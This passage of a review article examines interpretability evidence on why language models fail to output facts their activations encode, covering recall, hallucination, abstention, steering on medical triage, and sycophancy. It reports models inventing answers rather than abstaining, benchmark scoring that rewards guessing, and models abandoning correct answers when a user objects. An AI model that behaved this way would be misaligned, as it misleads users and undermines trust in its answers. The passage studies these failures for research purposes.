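The left part is the baseline preference between the two tokens, and the right part is what this question adds. Suppose the baseline gives the correct city 4 points and a more familiar city 6, and the question adds 7 points to the correct city and 6.5 to the other. The margin is (4 − 6) + (7 − 6.5) = −1.5. The question adds 0.5 more points to the correct city, which is too little to make up its 2-point deficit in the baseline.

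In the experiments, the baseline favored the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and the baseline tended to be higher for more frequent tokens. Removing the direction associated with token frequency corrected the first token in only about 2% to 5% of failures, so frequency is not the main obstacle.

A stronger edit to the final activation raised its support for the correct token to the median level in the model's successful answers. This corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size corrected fewer than 1%. However, only 30% to 38% of the full answers the models then wrote were correct.

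The edit does not show that the model had the answer, because the researchers had to know the correct token to push toward it. Adding a constant in the toy model at the start could also produce right answers without any evidence in the activations. The comparison between failures confirms this problem, since readable failures were no easier to correct than unreadable ones, and among pairs with similar margins they were harder to correct in all eight models.

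Rewording the question is a more informative test. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the activation at the last position, three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing run. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the activation came from a different question. The upper layers could produce the right answer from a suitable activation, so in these cases the earlier layers had not retrieved the fact strongly enough. As with Laubrock's patches, though, the activation may have carried the answer itself.

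### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens.

Such a cue could simply help a model guess. If the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a "P" makes Paris an obvious candidate. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model assigned about the same probability. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

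The models thus had some information about the right answer beyond what the cue gave them, but the preference is modest and hard to exploit without knowing the answer. When the researchers tried 36 possible first characters with Llama-3.1 8B, the model usually continued more confidently from its own wrong first character than from the correct one.

### Why thinking helps

Most of these questions require no chain of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues compared the same models with and without thinking. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it. The gains were no larger for questions labeled as needing several steps.

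Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. More repetition helped only up to a point and never fully matched real thinking over many attempts.

The rest comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then turned thinking off again and supplied the facts the model had listed, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model still answered correctly, but it did not when given meaningless text of similar length instead. Lists of recalled facts also helped more than meaningless text across the benchmarks.

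Thinking therefore seems to help mainly with retrieval. The facts the model recalls while thinking become input for later positions, where they help it bring the answer from its weights into its activations. In this respect, thinking repairs the representation at the position where the answer forms, even though training had already stored the fact in the weights.

Thinking can also introduce errors. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts in the model's thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions account for some of this difference, since they lead to more mistakes in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts that stated at least one fact and no false ones raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

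### Choosing a remedy

If a model cannot produce a fact even after reading the text that leads up to it, longer thinking is unlikely to help much. The model needs the fact in its training data, more capacity to store it, or a document that supplies it when it answers. Encoding failures fell from Gemma 3 1B to 27B, which shows how much size can help. A model that has learned a fact in only one direction also needs different training, either on text that states the fact in both orders or with an objective that makes it predict both entities.

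A model that fails to recall a stored fact can sometimes recall it if the question is reworded or if the model thinks before answering. Rewording is unreliable, however. Ruscio and Thompson found some questions where the format determined whether the model answered correctly, but Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two styles of wording they tested.

How a developer trains a model to think may also matter. In GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, thinking made correct answers more consistent. Merely prompting the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right almost every time. The models also differ in developer, size and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training them to think.

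*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested post-training more directly. By default, four reasoning models did not do their best thinking on factual questions, and explicitly telling them to think step by step helped. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then taught models to recall stored facts better. The strongest models in WikiProfile could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by thinking, and a developer could use such training to reduce the compute that thinking requires.

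## Hallucination on questions that have no answer

A hallucination can involve both a representation failure and a readout failure. The model's activations may lack the answer but contain a clear signal that the answer is missing. If the model makes up an answer anyway, the missing answer is a representation failure, and the failure to use the signal is a readout failure.

Models can hallucinate answers to several kinds of question. Some have no answer that anyone could know, such as who will win an election in 2060. Others are about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or a fact that the model never stored, as opposed to one it stored but fails to recall. A better readout cannot supply the missing answer, but it might make the model abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

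### Llama's answers to unanswerable questions

A 2026 experiment looked for such a signal in Meta's post-trained model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used SelfAware, a set of 2,338 answerable questions from existing tests and 1,031 questions that have no definite answer because they are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. By layer 15 of 32, a linear probe at the last position of the prompt distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on each class, so guessing scores 50%.) Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

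The model also abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether a question had an answer. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions may still have been appropriate, since the model may not have known the answers.

The experimenters then took the difference between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions at layer 15 and measured each question's position along that direction. Negative values are on the unanswerable side.

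| Questions | Number | Mean position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model answered | 1,696 | +1.43 | 1.11 |
| Answerable, model abstained | 641 | +1.56 | 0.94 |
| Unanswerable, model abstained | 252 | −1.47 | 1.24 |
| Unanswerable, model answered | 780 | −1.82 | 1.05 |

In the last two rows, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lie further toward the unanswerable side, on average, than those it declined, so a weak signal in borderline cases does not explain the failure to abstain. But the difference is small. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, an answered question lies further toward the unanswerable side than a declined one in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The difference also does not show that a stronger signal makes the model answer. Philosophical questions, for example, might lie far toward the unanswerable side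 and also invite discussion.

The probe may also have detected something other than answerability, such as topic or wording, because the two kinds of question came from different sources. The experiment did not test how well a classifier could tell them apart using only the text.

The behavioral labels are also uncertain. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, judged whether Llama had abstained, and the experimenters checked 15 of its judgments by hand. They agreed with all 15, but a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 18%. When Llama replied to a subjective question by setting out several views, the judge may have counted the reply as an answer, even though such a reply need not contain anything false. The experiment also covered only one model, and it did not intervene on the model's activations, so it cannot show whether the signal influences abstention.

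### Changing the signal

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did intervene, using an earlier Llama model and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had to judge whether a given passage contained the answer to a question. In two of their four datasets, the unanswerable examples paired a question with a similar passage that did not answer it, so the question's wording alone could not reveal the label.

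Their results partly support the worry about wording. When they tested a trained classifier on datasets it had not seen, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 30.2% on average. The share fell by only 7.4% for a direction computed from the difference between class averages. A high score on one dataset can depend on cues specific to that dataset. But directions from the passage questions also worked on SelfAware, which suggests that its unanswerable questions share something with these passages beyond their wording.

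Adding the direction strongly enough made a model abstain about 96% of the time, and removing it made the model answer even when the passage was insufficient. The readout can therefore respond to this signal. However, adding the direction made the model abstain almost as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Like the constant in the toy example, this changed the output without making the output depend on the right variable.

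### Features for known and unknown names

For questions about people, films, cities and songs, the signal may be whether the model recognizes the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 models on facts about such entities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active almost only on one of the two groups. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

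They found these features in the base model and tested them in the post-trained version on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, while strengthening the known-entity feature lowered them slightly. In one case, strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Post-training therefore seems to have connected a signal already in the base model to refusal, much as it repaired some base models' answers to negated statements.

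The same features also affect recall. Certain attention heads move facts about an entity from its name to the last position. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended less to unknown names, and that strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to known names too. A false "unknown" signal could therefore both trigger a refusal and prevent the model from retrieving a fact it has stored.

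*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and promotes refusal. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because these features suppressed the group. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, because nothing suppressed the group. Artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

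This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led to a refusal. The readout followed a signal of familiarity, which did not indicate whether the model knew a paper by Karpathy. The model therefore seems to have represented neither the answer nor the fact that it lacked one, which would make this hallucination a representation failure, unless a more specific signal was present elsewhere in the activations.

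These interventions required large changes to the models' activations. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the activations, and saw weaker effects in two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues also used changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and found that activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

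### Uncertain and confident errors

A signal that the answer is missing should be most useful for errors the model makes confidently, since these are hardest to notice from the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* with 4,000 factual questions. Each of three models answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with random sampling. When all six answers were wrong, they classed the error as confident if at least four of the five samples repeated the most probable answer, and as uncertain if at most two did.

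They then steered the models toward "unknown", using the difference between average activations on questions that had a correct answer among the six and on questions that didn't. The table shows how much this raised the abstention rate, in percentage points.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
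| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

In Gemma, this replaced about 59 uncertain and 12 confident errors with abstentions, and lost five correct answers. The benefit outweighed the loss, but nearly all of the model's 576 confident errors remained. A probe for missing answers also flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 points. So the signal itself seems weak for many confident errors, as in the Karpathy example.

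The direction may represent a tendency to abstain in addition to missing knowledge. The prompts allowed "I don't know", and the models already gave that response to 57% to 78% of the questions. Most of the examples without a correct answer that Sadeghi and Becker used to compute the direction were therefore abstentions. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only about a quarter of the SelfAware questions, which shows how much abstention depends on the prompt and the questions.

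Steering the model only on the questions that the probe flagged preserved more correct answers. In Llama, the share of correct answers lost fell from 7% to 2%, while 65% of the gain on uncertain errors remained.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers train and evaluate models explains both the missing answer and the failure to abstain.

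Base models can learn spelling from patterns in their training data, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once, even if the training data contain no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should give wrong answers for at least about 20% of birthdays.

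Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most benchmarks reward guessing. In one study, nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

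A penalty for errors changes this. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For example, a penalty of 3 corresponds to t = 0.75, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The table gives the expected score for answering. Abstaining scores 0.

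| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When scoring does not penalize wrong answers, training does not push a model to connect a signal of missing knowledge to abstention, however accurate the signal is. This fits the Llama results but does not establish that scoring caused them. Repeating the experiment on Llama's base model would help show whether post-training weakened the connection or never made it.

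*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reducing errors lowers a model's score under ordinary scoring. Four models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

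| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject it.

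Another experiment stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more when the rule favored abstaining, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Adding the consistency check improved their scores, so comparing two answers gave information about reliability that the models had not fully used when answering once.

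### Training models to abstain

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to use a reward with three levels, such as 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. According to *TIAR* (2026), earlier work showed that such rewards reduce hallucination, while rewards with only two levels encourage guessing.

The drawback is that the model may also stop answering questions it could get right. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-level rewards can cause so much abstention early in training that the model never recovers. This may be because, by the arithmetic above, with a penalty of 1, abstaining earns more on average than answering any question the model currently gets right less than half the time, including those it could learn to answer. The training method compares several responses to the same question, so once all of them are abstentions, they earn the same reward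 and the model learns nothing from them.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. A single reward for all questions can move a model along this trade-off, but it does not depend on which questions the model can answer.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets a different reward for abstaining on each question when training models that search for information. It estimates the probability that the model answers the question correctly when it cannot abstain. The lower this probability, the higher the reward. The method then lowers the reward if the model abstains too often across a batch of questions, and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

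A reward of this kind should favor a readout that uses the model's signal of missing knowledge. But training could instead change the encoder or teach the model to abstain on certain topics. Researchers could help distinguish these outcomes by using probes fitted before training and by testing the model on new topics with both answerable and unanswerable questions.

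## Missed medical emergencies that steering did not correct

If a model's activations contain the right answer, steering might make the model give that answer without retraining. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that required action, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Yet linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

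Basu and colleagues concluded that the model represented the hazards internally but did not act on that information, and that current methods cannot reliably correct this failure. If they are right, it is a readout failure that steering does not repair, which would be evidence against the expectation that small changes are enough to fix such failures.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

The other model, Steerling-8B, routes its computation through 33,732 labeled medical concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1 that a researcher can overwrite. For each case, Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, then set those activations to various values and found that zero worked best.

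The other three attempts used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards. The other two were nearly identical and one layer apart. In both, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by a strength, and added it at the last position. Basu and colleagues call the version at layer 22 activation patching, although it adds a direction instead of replacing activations.

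| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
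| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Steering the hazard concepts corrected 20% of Steerling's misses and lost 53% of its correct detections, which was no better than steering random concepts. Much of the change may be ordinary variation between sampled answers. Steerling originally flagged 36% of the hazards in these cases. If it had answered every case again with a 36% chance of flagging each hazard, it would on average have corrected 36% of the misses and lost 64% of the detections. Suppressing random concepts produced similar figures, correcting 31% and losing 62%. The researchers trained no probes on Steerling, so there is little evidence that its misses were readout failures.

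In Qwen, the directions did no better than a random direction at strength 1. At strength 10, the layer 23 direction corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. More importantly, their comparison leaves out the 256 harmless cases. A direction that made Qwen flag every case would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, so the best result in the table could partly reflect more false alarms.

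### The reported gap of 53 points

Basu and colleagues calculated a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior by subtracting the detection rate of 45.1% from the AUROC of 98.2%. These are different quantities, because the detection rate depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. A model that flagged every case would have a detection rate of 100%. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct in 70%, a gap of 26 points.

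Part of this smaller gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it could overlook advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. At least 40 of the 79 misses therefore counted as detections under the refined version, and steering had little to correct in those answers.

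The scoring also affects the steering direction, because the original program determined which hazards counted as detected or missed. The direction may therefore partly separate two ways of phrasing the same advice.

### What the probe may have detected

Of the 400 cases, 200 were vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from a US public health insurance program, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A probe could therefore score well just by distinguishing the two sources.

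Suppose a probe gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. A hazardous case scores 1 with probability 132/144 = 0.917, and a harmless case scores 0 with probability 188/256 = 0.734. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = 0.917 · 0.734 + ½ (0.917 · 0.266 + 0.083 · 0.734) ≈ 0.83.

Basu and colleagues reported the models' answers separately for each source, but not the probe's results. The probe made 15 errors across all 400 cases. Even if all 15 were among the 200 physician-written cases, it classified 185 of those correctly, while always guessing "hazardous" would have got 132 right. The probe must therefore have detected something besides the source. The evidence is much weaker for the real messages, because the 15 errors could include all 12 hazardous ones.

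The probe may have detected words associated with emergencies rather than a judgment that the patient was in danger. It used activations averaged over all positions in the prompt, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer and 0.954 at layer 3. Averages from such early layers depend largely on which words a text contains, and words about overdoses or chest pain may be enough to separate most of these cases. A classifier trained on the words alone, like the one Laubrock used for authorship, would show how much the later layers add, but Basu and colleagues did not report one.

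The probe averaged over the whole prompt, while steering added directions only at the last position. The hazard information may never have reached that position in a form the later layers could use.

### Directions that detect and directions that control

Even a probe that detects a real judgment of hazard may give the wrong direction for steering. An example with two coordinates shows why. Let y be +1 for a hazard and −1 otherwise, and let n be normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is

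z = (y + 3n, n),

and the output depends only on the first coordinate. A probe that computes z₁ − 3z₂ recovers y exactly. But a step of length 1 along the probe's direction, (1, −3)/√10, raises the first coordinate by only 0.32. It mostly changes the second coordinate, which other parts of the model may use. The difference between the class averages points along (1, 0), so a step of length 1 in that direction raises the first coordinate by 1. As a detector, however, this direction has an AUROC of only about 0.68.

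Sadeghi and Becker measured this effect in three language models. They built a series of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for variation within the classes and gives a good detector, while a very large λ gives Δμ itself. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, it worked about as well as Δμ, so the size of the problem depends on the concept.

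The triage directions were also differences between averages, in this case the averages for detected and missed hazards. At layer 23, the cosine between the triage direction and the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Basu and colleagues did not try steering along the hazardous-versus-harmless direction.

Steering with a difference between average activations can also backfire. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. This difference perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things, but adding it to the model's activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The researchers then built a direction from the output layer's weights for words that tend to open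 a cautious answer, and rotated it 15 degrees toward a direction for refusals. On questions with subtler inventions, this raised refusals from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

Steering could therefore change the behavior, even though an obvious direction had made it worse. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed. On an easier set of 20 invented questions, the model refused 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

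A probe's accuracy does not predict whether adding its direction to a model will change behavior as intended. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. At the same layer, probes predicted eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks about equally well, with R² values of 0.792 and 0.795, but their directions were almost perpendicular. Adding the tool direction at strength 3 raised the number of tool calls per task from 1.3 to 4.3, most of them web searches. Adding the risk direction made the agent ask the user fewer questions, but it did not take more action instead.

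The risk direction did suppress behavior, so Yap's description of it as causally inert is too strong. The two probes also predicted different traits, and one trait may be harder to steer than the other. Still, the comparison shows that two directions can have equal probe accuracy and very different effects.

### Were the interventions strong enough?

Setting random sparse autoencoder features also left every triage answer unchanged, so this test may have been unable to affect the model at all. The autoencoder was also poorly suited to the test, because Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its features were active at once.

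With the layer 23 direction, corrections minus losses rose from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, the highest strength tested. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered another copy of Qwen 2.5 7B. They adjusted the strength to the layer, looked for the strongest setting that still produced normal text, and added the direction at every position in the prompt and the answer. They could steer 47 of 67 behaviors. Basu and colleagues used fixed strengths between 0.5 and 10 at a single position, so they may have stayed well below the strongest usable setting.

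The effect of steering can also depend on its timing. In Yap's agent, a direction that otherwise strongly increased independent action had no detectable effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing. That model has recurrent layers, so the result may not hold for Qwen 2.5, which has none.

### How reliable steering is in general

Much of the optimism about steering goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the paper found a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and that of LLaMA 7B's answers. But the comparison mixed two tasks, since the probes judged answers already in the input while the model had to write its own.

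At each token the model generates, their method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%. Alpaca's accuracy at picking the true answer from a list rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9%. The gains also depended on the choice of direction. In LLaMA 7B, steering along the probes' directions raised the combined score from 30.5% to only 34.8%, while steering along the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%.

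Later tests of steering have been less encouraging. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, where steering often worked on average but did nothing or backfired on some inputs. Steering was more reliable when the steering direction clearly separated activations with the behavior from those without it. In the triage study, the layer 23 direction separated detected from missed hazards only moderately (AUROC 0.814), so modest results were to be expected.

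Prompting often works better than steering. On LLaMA 7B, example answers in the prompt raised the combined score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. No steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects, such as worse reasoning or less relevant answers.

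One method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), had beaten prompting on an earlier benchmark that combines the intended effect with fluency and relevance, but its advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of side effects. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the model from the triage study, Ong and colleagues found that steering one behavior significantly changed another in about half of the pairs they tested.

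### What follows from a failed attempt

A failed steering attempt may only reflect a poor choice of direction, layer or strength. It is stronger evidence about the model if the same procedure can clearly change the behavior in question. Basu and colleagues could have increased the steering strength until Qwen flagged nearly every case as an emergency, then checked whether weaker steering corrected more misses than it added false alarms.

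Even if steering failed thoroughly in this way, the model could still have a readout failure. Adding the same vector to every case, like the constant in the toy example at the start, can make the model more likely to flag hazards without making its answers depend more on the hazard information.

Retraining Qwen's later layers on labeled cases, with the earlier layers frozen, would be a better test. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers likely misses to a person. The monitor would not have to control the model's answers, but it would have to work on real messages, and 12 hazards are too few to show that it does.

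## Sycophancy when a user disputes a correct answer

Unlike the triage cases, tests of sycophancy include a user who pushes the model toward a wrong answer. In the standard test, a model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record whether the model changes its answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked whether Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answered humans, but when the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", it apologized and switched to Stegosaurus. A shorter version puts the user's opinion next to the question, as in "I think the answer is B".

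### Which answers count

Testing whether a model abandons correct information under pressure requires questions that it answers correctly without pressure. If it lacks the information, the user's opinion may be the best evidence available, and agreeing is reasonable. In Genadi and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 4B answered 57% of the questions incorrectly after the user objected, but this includes the 36% that it answered incorrectly both before and after the objection. The model changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of the questions, or about 41% of those it had first answered correctly. On another 11%, the objection led it to correct a mistake.

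In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions they could not have answered correctly anyway, so it does not measure how often the opinion turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Counting only correct answers is not quite enough either, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, therefore also swapped the letters and texts of the options and kept a question only if the model chose the right answer after every swap.

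### The override account

Wang and colleagues argue that a user's opinion overrides what the model has learned. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. With no opinion in the prompt, the model formed a preference for the right answer at around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt included a wrong opinion, the model came to prefer the user's answer instead.

With the user's opinion present, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer, so "override" is not quite the right word for this result. The patching test in the same study adds little. Replacing the activation at layer 32 with one from a run without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, but layer 32 is the last layer, where the activation already contains the chosen answer.

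Chen and colleagues located the effect more precisely by patching one layer at a time. In the same Llama model, the opinion began to affect the last position around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onward. A few attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

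The model could therefore still find the right answer when the user's opinion was blocked, which is good evidence of a readout failure. The fault is in how the last position collects information from the rest of the prompt. In the later layers, the heads that normally carry the right answer carried the user's answer instead. Someone who looked only at those heads might conclude that the model had a representation failure.

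### Steering the attention heads

To try to correct the behavior, Genadi and colleagues trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave in to the user from those in which it did not, then steered selected attention heads away from giving in. The counts in the table match their published percentages if the test set had 164 questions.

| Model and treatment | First answer right | Of these, gave way | First answer wrong | Of these, corrected |
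|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 86 | 35 | 78 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B, steered | 90 | 31 | 74 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85 | 44 | 79 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random direction | 89 | 38 | 75 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, told to stay truthful | 96 | 36 | 68 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, steered | 84 | 21 | 80 | 18 |

In Llama, steering cut the rate of giving way from 52% to 25%. The model still corrected its own mistakes about as often as before, so the drop did not simply reflect a general resistance to changing its answers. The improvement in Gemma is too small to rule out chance. On a second set of questions, MMLU, steering lowered Llama's rate only from 63.9% to 58.8%, about as much as an instruction to stay truthful did.

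The user's pushback was the same in every dialogue, so the model could not use it to determine which answer was right. The model had to work that out from its own knowledge or from its first answer, which was still in the conversation.

By contrast, steering toward truthfulness, with the kind of direction used in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made both the first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce how often the model gave way when the user disagreed. Better access to the facts may therefore not be enough to keep a model from abandoning a correct answer.

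### A single weight matrix

Noël (2026), in *Belief Without Justification*, traced sycophancy to an even smaller part of the network. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with its own strength. In ten of eleven post-trained models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the strongest directions of a single MLP matrix controlled sycophancy. Weakening these directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts.

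The edit failed only on Mistral 7B, because the effect there was spread over many directions. Noël predicted this from the matrix before making the edit.

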